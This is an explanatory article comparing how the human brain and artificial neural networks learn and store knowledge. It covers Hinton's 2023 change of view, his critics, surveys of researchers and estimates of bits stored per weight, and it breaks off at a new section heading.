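# AI and the human brain compared: where machines lead, where people lead, and what the comparison shows

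## Brains, artificial networks and the older case for the brain

The human brain and artificial intelligence (AI) systems built from artificial neural networks both learn by changing the strength of connections between many simple parts. For decades, many researchers who built these networks assumed that the brain learned better. Since 2023 some of them, most prominently the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, have said that AI already beats people in certain respects. Others point to things that people do easily and machines still do badly.

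AI's abilities are uneven enough to give both camps evidence. GPT-6 Astra, a model that the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, can solve problems in research-level mathematics. Two months later it did badly at loading a washing machine and a dishwasher, which most adults can do while thinking about something else. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), gave nine AI models control of a simulated humanoid robot and set them ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practised every task five times, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong reported in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that none of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the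 models put a total of five dishes in the rack.

Robots can do some laundry. Popular Science's *Robots are finally folding towels* describes a purpose-built machine from the French firm Gobano Robotics. The firm says the machine folded towels for 18 hours with a 99.5% success rate, at 68% of a human worker's pace. Part of robots' shortfall comes from their control software rather than their models. Laurente-Ticong also describes an experiment with physical robot arms in which new control software, with no change of model, raised the success rate at standing three bottles upright from five attempts in ten to ten in ten. Still, a person can do both tasks without a purpose-built body or new software.

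### Neurons, units and weights

A neuron is a nerve cell that collects signals from other neurons and, when their combined strength is great enough, sends an electrical pulse along a fibre to further neurons. The contact point between two neurons is called a synapse. At most synapses, according to *Dynamic Control of Synaptic Adhesion and Organizing Molecules in Synaptic Plasticity*, the pulse makes the sending neuron release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and provoke a response in the receiving neuron. Synapses can grow stronger or weaker, and neuroscientists think these changes are a large part of learning. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, describes the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that neurons that fire together strengthen their links. Artificial networks needed a different learning rule to solve complicated problems.

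An artificial neural network copies the brain's general arrangement in a much simplified form. Each of its units is a small calculation in a computer program. The unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. A weight is an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit affects another, so it plays roughly the role of a synapse's strength in a brain. Either can be called a "connection". In *Deep Learning*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) uses handwritten digits as an example. One layer of units holds the image, one or more "hidden" layers transform it, and the output units stand for the possible answers. "Deep" learning means that there are several hidden layers.

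Before training, the weights are more or less random and the network's answers are guesses. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights after its mistakes. Backpropagation makes this practical by calculating how much each weight contributed to an error, so that the program can adjust all the weights together to reduce it. Over many examples, these small adjustments enable the network to recognise digits without anyone writing rules for what a 7 looks like.

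A large language model is a network of this kind that learns to predict what comes next in a passage of text. In pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, it learns from a very large body of writing before it is given any particular task. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The nine models in the robot test were all language models, and they steered the robot by writing code.

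### How large the brain is

The usual figures for the human brain are 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. Both are less certain than their wide use suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the neuron figure to a 2009 study of four men's brains, in which the counts ranged from about 79 to 95 billion. Four brains are too few to estimate the average precisely. The 95% confidence interval is the sample mean plus or minus *t* × *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation, *n* is the number of brains and *t* is a factor that grows as the sample shrinks. For these brains, that gives 86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4, or about 73 to 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same technique on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion, with an interval of about 61 to 73 billion. The women were older and their brains lighter, but Goriely found no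 satisfactory explanation for the gap.

The number of synapses is even less certain. Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, found the figure of 100 trillion in a leading neuroscience textbook, where it amounts to roughly 1,000 synapses per neuron. Other studies he collected give 10,000 or even 30,000 per neuron, and one puts the neocortex (most of the brain's folded outer sheet) alone at 150 trillion. He estimates the total by multiplying the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and halving the result, because every synapse belongs to two neurons. For 86 billion neurons, that gives 43 trillion synapses at 1,000 per neuron and about 1,300 trillion at 30,000. The familiar 100 trillion is therefore an order-of-magnitude estimate and may be too low.

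### The claim that brains learn from less

Before about 2022, the case for the brain was that it learned from far less data, had richer hardware, and had perception, movement and common sense that machines lacked.

Much of the argument about data came from video games. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind presented a network, the DQN, that learned to play 49 Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It reached human level or better on 29 of them. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examined one of the others, *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and has to get inside before time runs out. After about 924 hours of play, the network scored less than 10% as much as DeepMind's professional gamer, who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions later reached 96% of the gamer's score,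 but the one whose learning curve was available stood at 46% after 231 hours and below 3.5% after two, barely above random play. Two of the researchers then tried the game. After watching two minutes of expert play and practising for at most 20 minutes, both matched or beat the gamer's average. This was an informal test, with only two people playing in a browser, but the gap is so wide that a larger sample would hardly close it.

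A reviewer of the paper objected that the person and the network are not doing the same task, because the person comes to *Frostbite* after years of seeing objects move, handling tools and perhaps playing other games, while the network starts from nothing. In machine learning terms, the person has a rich prior, which is what a learner already knows or assumes before it sees examples of a new task. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was their own point. They argued that people never start from scratch, and that a machine needs a comparable prior if it is to learn like a person.

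The reply is fair. The experiment compared 924 hours of learning by a learner with almost no prior to two hours by a learner with an excellent one, so it does not show whether the brain also has a better procedure for adjusting its connections. Pretraining has since given artificial networks a large prior of their own, which reopens the question.

Marcus used an invented word to illustrate his charge that deep learning is "data hungry". A person who is told that a *schmister* is a sister over the age of 10 but under 21 can say at once whether any friend or relative has one. In an experiment that he and colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-old infants picked up an abstract pattern in a made-up language after two minutes of listening. Deep learning, he wrote, had no mechanism for learning an abstraction from a definition in words, and worked best with thousands, millions or even billions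 of examples. Present-day language models can use a new word from a one-sentence definition, which undercuts his first point. His point about data still holds, because the models can do this only after pretraining on far more text than any person reads.

### The claim that brains have richer hardware

The brain's numerical advantage in hardware looked decisive. In 2012, Hinton and two of his students set off the deep-learning boom with an image-recognition network. It had 650,000 units and, by Marcus's account, 60 million adjustable parameters, nearly all of them weights. The brain's 100 trillion synapses outnumber those parameters by more than a million to one.

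Older estimates of computing speed also favored the brain. In *The Universal Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) compared the circuits that detect edges and motion in the human retina with computer programs that do similar work. He concluded that matching one retina would take a billion calculations per second, then the speed of a leading supercomputer. Extrapolating from the retina, he estimated that matching a whole brain would take ten thousand such machines. The extrapolation is the weak step because it relies on the rest of the brain being built like the retina.

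The individual parts also looked richer than their artificial counterparts. A weight in an artificial network is a single number, while a synapse both passes on signals and stores some of what the brain has learned, as *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* points out. Human neurons in the upper layers of the cortex also have larger branching trees and more synapses than those of rodents. Hinton saw a lesson for engineers in the brain's wiring. According to VentureBeat, he said at a Google conference in 2019 that where one area of the cortex sends signals to another along a perceptual pathway, there is always a pathway back, while most computer vision models had no such feedback.

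None of this established that the brain *learned* better. The number of connections limits how much a system can store, but how well it learns also depends on how it changes those connections. Nobody knew enough about how the brain does this to compare it with artificial networks.

### Moravec's paradox

The third claim is known as Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to make a computer perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. Others, including the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Marvin Minsky, said much the same in the 1980s. It is a paradox because people rank the difficulty the other way round, thinking it harder to play chess than to pick up a chess piece.

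Moravec based the observation on the history of his field. By 1965 computers could prove geometry theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and at Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as first-year college students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed.

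Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became efficiently organised for these tasks. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and the brain is not especially good at it. People overrate their reasoning because nothing competed with them at it until recently, and they overlook their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it, as do most animals. On this account, common sense is also one of the old skills. Moravec noted that a medical program of the time might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles.

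The argument is plausible, but Moravec made it after the fact, introducing it with the words "in hindsight". It also depended on the AI methods of its day. Hinton raised this objection when asked about the 1988 sentence in *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, an On the Media interview recorded in January 2023. He said that reasoning was easy and perception hard for symbolic AI, in which programmers supply explicit facts and rules. Reasoning by analogy, he said, is also easy for large networks that learn for themselves, and he considers it the most natural kind of reasoning for people too.

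By then the perceptual half of the paradox had weakened considerably. Lake and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that networks were approaching human level on some tests of object recognition. Critics in those years stressed how brittle the new skills were. Marcus cites a system that had mastered the Atari game *Breakout* but failed when researchers moved the paddle to a different height on the screen. In another study he cites, sixteen systems answered questions about short passages with an average accuracy of 75%, which fell to 36% when the researchers inserted a distracting sentence. Such results suggested that the systems had learned regularities of the test rather than the concepts a person would use. The half of the paradox about movement has lasted better, as the unloaded washing machine of 2026 indicates. Moravec never thought the gap was permanent. In 1991 he expected computer hardware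 to match the brain in less than fifty years.

### Three separate questions

People arguing for the brain, and later those arguing against it, have often treated three questions as one: whether brains or artificial networks do a task better, which of them learn better, and whether they work alike. These questions need different evidence, and answering one does not settle the others.

A machine can outperform people at a task without learning anything. Moravec recalls that in 1989 a computer calculated pi to more than a billion decimal places. The longest calculation by hand, which William Shanks published in 1873 after several years of work, ran to 707 places and was wrong after the 527th. The computer was following a program that people had written, so its better result doesn't show whether machines or people learn better.

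Equal scores can hide very different learning. The best *Frostbite* network came within 4% of the professional gamer's score, but the two needed very different amounts of play to get there. Only a record of how scores rose with practice can show that difference.

Whether brains and artificial networks work alike depends on what happens inside them, and some likeness there can go along with a large difference in learning. Lake and colleagues observe that the best networks came close to human accuracy on the standard test of handwritten digits after training on 6,000 images of each digit. A person can learn to recognise an unfamiliar character from one example, and can then also draw new versions of it and break it into strokes. Yet image networks that needed so many examples also proved useful for predicting how neurons respond in the visual cortex of humans and macaques. A machine might also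 learn better than a brain by a procedure that no brain uses, as Hinton came to suspect in 2023.

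## Researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

Hinton built his career on the assumption that the brain was the right model for AI. In a StarTalk interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he recalls a school friend telling him in the 1960s that a memory might be spread over many brain cells. He has wondered ever since how the brain stores what it learns. In WBUR's *The 'Godfather of AI' says we can't afford to get it wrong* (2025), he says most AI researchers at the time took logic as their model rather than biology, and thought that a network starting from random connection strengths could never learn anything complicated.

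They were wrong about that, and Hinton kept getting useful ideas from the brain. He listed some of them on 7 October 2023 in a panel at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), recorded by its Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM (2023)). Dropout, a training method that switches off units at random, came from thinking about neurons that fail to fire when they should. Engineers also changed the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, after two colleagues told Hinton that the old rule was a poor model of a neuron.

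At the same panel, he said that for 50 years he had thought making an AI system a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but "I no longer really believe that". He called this a radically new thought.

### What changed Hinton's mind

Hinton dated the change to the spring of 2023, when he was trying to make computing use less energy. He explains his reasoning most clearly in the abstract of a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* Digital computers need a lot of power and precisely made chips, but exactly the same network can run on any number of them. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the electrical quirks of its own parts, much as a brain does. Whatever it learned, though, would depend on those quirks and would be lost when the hardware failed. Hinton calls this mortal computation. Once he had recognized this drawback,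 the digital machines he had been trying to improve on seemed to him the better design.

Rothman reports that Hinton also grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Hamilton (2023) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* that by early May Hinton had left Google and was telling interviewers he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people.

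He has given four main grounds for thinking that the machines may learn better:

- Large language models hold far more knowledge than any one person, in about a hundredth as many connections.
- Identical copies of a model can learn from different data and then pool what they have learned.
- Backpropagation works better in very large networks than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.
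- A pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples, which weakens the old claim that brains need less data.

On the last point, he said that researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. The reviewer of the *Frostbite* experiment had made much the same objection years earlier.

Hinton also made concessions. At MIT he said that the networks were still smaller than the brain and used too much energy for evolution ever to have produced them. He also hedged his main claim, saying that digital intelligence was "probably" better and calling this his "current belief". He still saw the brain as a source of ideas, and expected engineers to adopt "fast weights", an idea from neuroscience that is not yet widely used. Today's hardware is efficient because it runs many examples through the same weights at once, but fast weights would be different for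 every example.

Hinton's numbers were less precise than his argument. In the first week of May 2023, Hamilton quoted him as saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any single human. Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he put the figure at a thousand times in a talk that same week. By October, at MIT, he was saying about 10,000 times. He called the networks "not that much smaller" than the brain at the panel and "quite a lot smaller" in a television interview broadcast the same month, in which he gave them a trillion connections against the brain's 100 trillion. These figures are impressions of a large difference, not measurements.

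### Where Hinton stands in 2026

Hinton has kept his changed view. In a 2024 lecture reported by Analytics India Magazine, he added that machines might become smarter than people before anyone understands the brain. In 2026 he told the Big Technology podcast that he had suddenly realised digital systems have something "much better than our brains", by which he meant the ability of copies to share what they learn (CEOInterviews, *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*).

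Hinton was more careful in his StarTalk interview, released that February. When a presenter asked whether AI systems are better at learning than people, he answered that they are "solving a slightly different problem". A person has about 100 trillion connections and lives for two or three billion seconds, so the brain has to get as much as it can out of each experience. A language model has perhaps a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience, so it has to pack a lot of information into relatively few connections, which backpropagation does very well. Hinton sees this difference as a reason to think the brain uses some other procedure.

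Hinton's claim in the interview is weaker than the "new and better form of intelligence" he spoke of in May 2023. If the brain and AI face different learning problems, each may be better at its own, and the brain could still be the better learner when experience is scarce. Hinton did not draw that conclusion, but it follows from what he said.

In November 2026 he discussed his forthcoming book on the American programme *Firing Line*. According to the Chinese translation in ifeng's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026), he said that he used to think superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but that it might now come within a few years. An account of the programme in the Hindi-language Amar Ujala (2026) gives a range of three to ten years. He also said that AI is already better at mathematics than almost all mathematicians, and about as good as people at persuasion.

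Hinton now also says that AI systems are conscious. Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* describes him as an outlier on this, in his field and among the public. A reader can reject this claim without rejecting the one about learning.

### Others who revised their views

Demis Hassabis, who trained as a neuroscientist and runs Google DeepMind, spoke at the same MIT panel and agreed with much of what Hinton had said. He had changed his mind earlier and more gradually. He said he realised around 2018 or 2019 that the leading systems were moving away from how the brain works. He was persuaded because the scaling laws seemed to be holding, with networks improving in a regular way as developers gave them more data and computing power.

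Hassabis had once thought that a machine might need a body, or at least a simulated world, to form abstract concepts. "It just turns out, there is this other way to do it," he told the panel. He compared the internet to the coal and oil that fuelled the Industrial Revolution, as a resource that happened to be available. But he changed his mind less than Hinton did. He concluded that engineers no longer need to follow the brain closely, and did not say that machines learn better than it does. He said machines still lacked planning, factual accuracy and memory for particular events, among other things.

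The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was still publishing examples of nonsense from a leading language model in 2022, but in a podcast interview in 2023 he said that newer models had shaken some of his deepest beliefs. The book that made his name, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), traces the mind to loops in which a system represents itself. He was particularly troubled that the models pass signals through their layers in one direction only, because he had not thought such a network could produce anything like deep thinking. His surprise may be a little overdone, since a language model takes in each word it has just produced before choosing the next, which is a kind of loop.

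Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, also changed his position in 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had mastered language sooner than he expected, and he concluded that human-level AI could be years away rather than many decades. He mainly revised his view of the timing and the danger, although people often list him beside Hinton. A researcher can expect machines to overtake people soon and still think that the brain learns better, because machines can make up for poor learning with more data.

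Hinton changed his mind a second time in 2026, when he shortened his timeline. He told *Firing Line* that he had talked to people inside the large technology companies and found them very worried. This change therefore relied partly on the judgement of others, unlike the one in 2023, for which he had offered arguments that anyone could examine.

### Researchers who still see a large human advantage

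One of the most direct challenges to Hinton's view of learning comes from his former student Ilya Sutskever, who helped build the image-recognition network of 2012 and later co-founded OpenAI. At the MIT panel, Sutskever said that models show flashes of brilliance alongside strange failures that no human would make. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he diagnosed the problem, saying that models generalise much worse than people do, meaning that they are much worse at applying what they have learned to new cases.

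Sutskever illustrated the point with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models are like a more extreme version of the first student, and that this helps explain why they can score well on tests and still make elementary mistakes in ordinary work.

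Sutskever also answered the claim that people learn quickly only because they start with a rich prior. He accepted that evolution may have equipped people for seeing and moving. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have equipped people specifically for them, and people still learn them quickly and reliably. He took this as a sign that the human learning procedure itself is better. The argument has force, but it has the same problem as the *Frostbite* example. Someone learning to program draws on language, years of schooling and a general sense of how objects and plans work, all of which they had before starting.

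Sutskever told the MIT audience that developers will build systems smarter than people. He disagrees with Hinton about whether current methods already learn better than a brain does.

LeCun doubts the methods themselves. He has argued for years that predicting text will not lead to human-level intelligence, because text describes only a small part of the world. A young child learns how objects behave by watching and handling them, and can then imagine what an action will do before trying it. LeCun wants machines to learn a similar "world model" from video and other sensory data. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start a company built on this idea, and he is pursuing it there in 2026. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a prize for their work on neural networks and have watched the same machines improve. They still disagree about how far those machines have come, so expertise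 in neural networks is not enough to settle the question.

Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at the California Institute of Technology who also works at Amazon, made a related argument at the MIT panel. His students had built software that beats any naturalist at recognising species, and a phone can now identify about 100,000 of them. But he said no machine came close to even "a lousy biologist" at thinking through an experiment and interpreting the results. He attributed the difference to causation. A system that only predicts can rely on correlations, but one that has to change the world needs to know what causes what, and it has to intervene to find out. Perona was describing the machines of 2023, and better ones could match a biologist at these tasks without refuting his point about causation. He also granted that machines have advantages no person can match, such as being able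 to pass on what they have learned as a batch of numbers.

Marcus has argued with Hinton for about thirty years. He went through Hinton's October 2023 television interview line by line (Marcus, in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*) and made two objections to the comparison with the brain. First, he argued that connections in the brain and in a chatbot are too different for their numbers to be compared. The brain has more than a thousand types of neuron, and it matters which types a connection joins. Second, he argued that what a chatbot holds is too patchy to call knowledge. One chatbot had generated a confident but false statement that Marcus owned a pet chicken named Henrietta. Others gave answers in which two kilograms of feathers weighed less than one kilogram of bricks, or could name Tom Cruise's mother but not identify her son.

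The first objection is weaker than it seems. If a biological connection is richer than an artificial one, the brain has even more capacity than its 100 trillion connections suggest, which makes it harder to explain why a person knows fewer facts than an AI model. Marcus is still right that simply counting connections settles little.

Hinton has since replied to complaints like the second, though not to Marcus by name. In the StarTalk interview he said that people make things up too, and gave the example of John Dean, who testified under oath about meetings in Richard Nixon's White House without knowing that tapes existed. Dean attributed statements to the wrong people and placed people at meetings they had not attended, but he was broadly right about the cover-up. Hinton thinks such errors make chatbots more like people.

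The example shows that a mind can make confident mistakes and still know a great deal, but it is little evidence of how often the mistakes happen or what kind they are. Dean was reconstructing old conversations, while most people asked whether an acquaintance keeps a chicken would either be right or notice that they were guessing. Marcus's examples are also three years old, and lists of errors go out of date quickly. Hinton told the MIT panel that he had lived through a long series of claims about what neural networks would never do, and that Marcus's collected works were "a nice history" of them.

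### What surveys of researchers measure

Surveys give a broader view of the field than individual statements. The research group AI Impacts has polled AI researchers several times, and two of its surveys fall on either side of Hinton's reversal. The first ran in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and drew 738 replies. The second ran in October 2023, the month of the MIT panel, and drew 2,778 replies from people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those invited. Grace and colleagues (2024) reported it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

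The 2022 and 2023 surveys both asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what society would adopt. In 2022 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. By the 2023 survey, little more than a year later, that date had moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, so Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter were part of a wider shift in the field's expectations.

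The dates are unreliable, though. Some respondents to the 2023 survey were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so the two answers should be close, but the 50% date for occupations was 2116, almost 70 years later than the date for tasks. A difference that large suggests many respondents had no settled forecast and were reacting to the wording.

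The surveys measure when researchers expect machines to reach a distant and demanding milestone, so even a reliable date would be poor evidence about whether machines learn better than brains today. The question covers *every* task, so a researcher who agrees with Hinton about learning could still give a late date because robots cannot load a dishwasher. Another who thinks brains learn far better could give an early date, expecting developers to overcome machines' weakness with more data and computing power. The question also covers cost, which has nothing to do with learning.

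### How much weight the testimony can bear

People who build these systems know things that outsiders don't, because they see models before release and see how performance changes as a network grows. Hassabis's change of mind rested on this kind of experience. Insiders also know that a striking demonstration can easily mislead. Sutskever said at MIT that when a chatbot solves a hard problem, it is difficult to tell whether it reasoned its way to the answer or its training data contained something similar.

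The same caution applies to Hinton's favourite example from that evening. He had asked GPT-4 what a compost heap has in common with an atom bomb, and it answered that both involve a chain reaction. Most people, he said, see no connection. But this was only one question, there is no record of how many people he asked, and there is no way to know whether the comparison was already in the training text. The example illustrates well what the model could do, but it is weak evidence that the model is better than people at finding analogies.

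Hinton's inside view has also been less direct since he left Google in 2023. In the StarTalk interview, he described a system that rewrites its own code to solve similar problems more efficiently next time, which he had heard about from a researcher he used to work with. Such reports may well be accurate, but outsiders cannot check them.

Hinton's change of mind is more persuasive because he had to give up a belief he had held for half a century. He also no longer has a financial stake in AI's success, according to The New Yorker. On *Firing Line* he argued that the public should trust experts who quit their jobs to speak out more than people who own AI companies, although he admitted that he had also been old enough to retire. His independence is a reason to think he is sincere, but he could still be wrong. In 2016 he said it was "quite obvious" that hospitals should stop training radiologists,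 and by Marcus's count machines had not replaced any radiologists seven years later.

Other researchers also have interests at stake, and these do not all favor the same conclusion. LeCun's company depends on language models falling short, and Sutskever left OpenAI to found a laboratory that is looking for better methods. Marcus has founded two AI companies and writes a newsletter known for its criticism of the field.

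The cases are few and not a random sample. Researchers who change their minds dramatically get interviewed more often than those who looked at GPT-4 and kept their old opinion. The researchers also influence one another, so agreement among five of them is much weaker evidence than agreement among five independent researchers. Sutskever was Hinton's student, Hassabis and Hinton worked for the same company, and on the MIT panel Hassabis began by saying that Hinton had already made many of his points.

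For these reasons the arguments matter more than who makes them, and some are much easier to check than others. Copies of a network can share what they learn, and this is an engineering fact that doesn't rest on anyone's testimony. The claim about few-shot learning can be tested by giving people and models the same unfamiliar task with the same number of examples. Sutskever's claim about generalisation can be tested by changing a task slightly and comparing how far the performance of people and models falls. The claim about knowledge per connection is harder to test, because someone first has to decide what counts as a piece of knowledge.

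The claim that backpropagation is better than the brain's learning procedure is the hardest to test because, as Hinton admits, the brain's procedure is still unknown. For now, researchers can compare only what the two achieve.

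## Counting connections, stored knowledge, computation and energy

Of Hinton's grounds for thinking that machines may learn better than people, the claim about knowledge and connections is the easiest to put into numbers. He gave it in a few sentences in his television interview of October 2023, which Digital Scholarship excerpts. Step by step, it runs:

- The biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections, and the human brain has about 100 trillion.
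- A chatbot knows far more than any one person.
- A chatbot therefore holds much more knowledge per connection.
- This suggests that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

The claims about quantity are mostly accurate, but they aren't enough to support the conclusion about learning. That conclusion also assumes that a synapse and a weight are comparable units of storage, that the brain's synapses exist to hold the kind of knowledge being counted, and that the brain had enough experience to fill them.

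### How many connections a model has

Hinton's trillion was a rough figure, because the companies behind the leading chatbots do not publish the sizes of their models. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimated them with a quiz of 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity. The questions cover facts such as the founding year of a minor museum, or the research field of a little-cited computer scientist and one real piece of that person's work. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to have them stored. Li gave the quiz to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, and found that each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. He then used this relationship to estimate the sizes of other models from their scores.

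For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is about 4.7 trillion weights, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. Above a trillion, the line is based on only two models. The method also assumes that the secret models store facts as densely as the published ones, so it cannot be evidence that they do. Still, a trillion connections looks like a reasonable figure for a large model of 2023 and a low one for the biggest models of 2026. The brain has perhaps 20 times as many connections as GPT-5.5, whereas Hinton put the difference at a hundredfold. The calculations below use his round figure of a trillion.

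### How much a weight can store

The usual unit for comparing a chatbot's knowledge with a person's is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits. For example, identifying a founding year among 500 equally likely years takes about 9 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage by inventing people. Their program gave each fictional person a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer, all drawn at random, and wrote the details up as short biographies. There were 67,200 possible dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 subjects and 263 employers. Leaving the name aside, one person therefore carries

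log₂(67,200 × 200 × 300 × 100 × 263) ≈ 47 bits.

The researchers trained language models of many sizes only on these biographies, which covered up to 20 million people, and calculated from the models' accuracy how many bits they must have stored. The models stored about 2 bits per weight across sizes and designs. Storing one fictional person took about 23 weights. The models could also use what they had stored, for instance to answer a direct question about someone's birthday.

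A different method gives a higher figure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings. Such strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorising them. The models memorised at most about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight with twice as many digits raised the average only from 3.5 bits to 3.8. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar test to its own family of small models and found a third, much lower figure of about 0.8 bits per weight. The figure evidently depends on the model and the data, but all three results lie within a factor of five of one another.

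These are upper limits, and real training falls short of them. Allen-Zhu and Li reached 2 bits only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in the training text, in various wordings. At 100 appearances, the figure dropped to 1 bit. When they mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, storage of the useful facts fell by a further factor of 20. Much of the internet resembles junk in this sense. Marking the start of each useful text, much as a web address identifies a Wikipedia page, recovered most of the loss.

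### How much a person retains

The standard estimate for people comes from *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer, 1986), which put the information a normal adult has retained from experience at around a billion bits. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) explains the method. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so that even a faint memory would count. Many of the experiments also tested people who had never seen the material, and the difference between the two groups' scores gave the amount remembered. Dividing this amount by the study time gave about 2 bits per second for every kind of material.

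At that rate, 70 years of 16-hour days would add up to about 3 billion bits. Forgetting lowers the total, and Landauer's other methods, including one based on the size of students' vocabularies, also gave results near a billion bits. Merkle considers the figure accurate to within a factor of ten.

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, later estimated that an adult English speaker has learned 12.5 million bits of information about the language itself, most of it the meanings of words. That is just over 1% of Landauer's total of a billion bits.

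The table sets a model with a trillion weights against Landauer's billion bits, using each of the storage figures in turn.

| How the model acquired its facts | Bits per weight | Total for a trillion weights | Multiple of one person's billion bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings, Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 trillion | 3,600 |
| Invented biographies met 1,000 times, Allen-Zhu and Li | 2 | 2 trillion | 2,000 |
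| Invented biographies met 100 times | 1 | 1 trillion | 1,000 |
| Random data, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 trillion | 800 |
| Biographies met 100 times amid junk | 0.05 | 0.05 trillion | 50 |

On the central estimates, the model holds a few thousand times as much knowledge as a person, which is within the range of figures Hinton gave from impression in 2023. All of these experiments used models with far fewer than a trillion weights, so the table extrapolates far beyond their results. It also treats every weight as a store of facts, although a real model needs some for grammar and reasoning. Still, only a very large error would remove the model's lead. The bottom row assumes poor conditions throughout, and the model still holds 50 times as much as a person.

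The difference is even larger per connection, because the brain has a hundred times as many connections as the model. A model that stores 2 bits per weight holds 200,000 times as much per connection as a person who stores one bit per 100,000 synapses.

### What the human figure leaves out

That ratio is suspiciously large, partly because Landauer counted only some of what a brain learns. Merkle notes that Landauer did not measure, for example, how much information goes into learning to ride a bicycle. People also learn to judge distances, recognise a voice through a wall and catch a falling cup, and nobody has a good way to express these skills in bits. The robots of 2026 that cannot load a dishwasher have too little of this kind of knowledge.

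Landauer distinguished the amount people remember from their underlying capacities when he answered a critic in *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988). In 1986 he had already speculated that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because they have far more hardware than they need to store those facts. If he was right, people store few facts per synapse partly because using facts well takes extra synapses.

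A chatbot probably stores more facts per connection than a brain does, even after a generous allowance for the synapses that the brain uses for skills the model lacks. If only 1% of the brain's synapses hold the kind of memory that Landauer measured, and the rest serve perception, movement and everything else, then a trillion synapses hold a billion bits. The model has the same number of weights and holds 2 trillion bits. Its advantage in bits per connection falls from a factor of 200,000 to a factor of 2,000.

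The claim is about facts, though, and AI has improved more in other areas. In a single-author preprint from a company, Li compared 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that newer models knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size. Over roughly the same period, scores on a test of graduate-level science questions rose by about two percentage points a month at constant size. A model can become much better at solving problems without storing more knowledge per connection, so knowledge per connection is a poor guide to how capable a system is.

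### A synapse is not a weight

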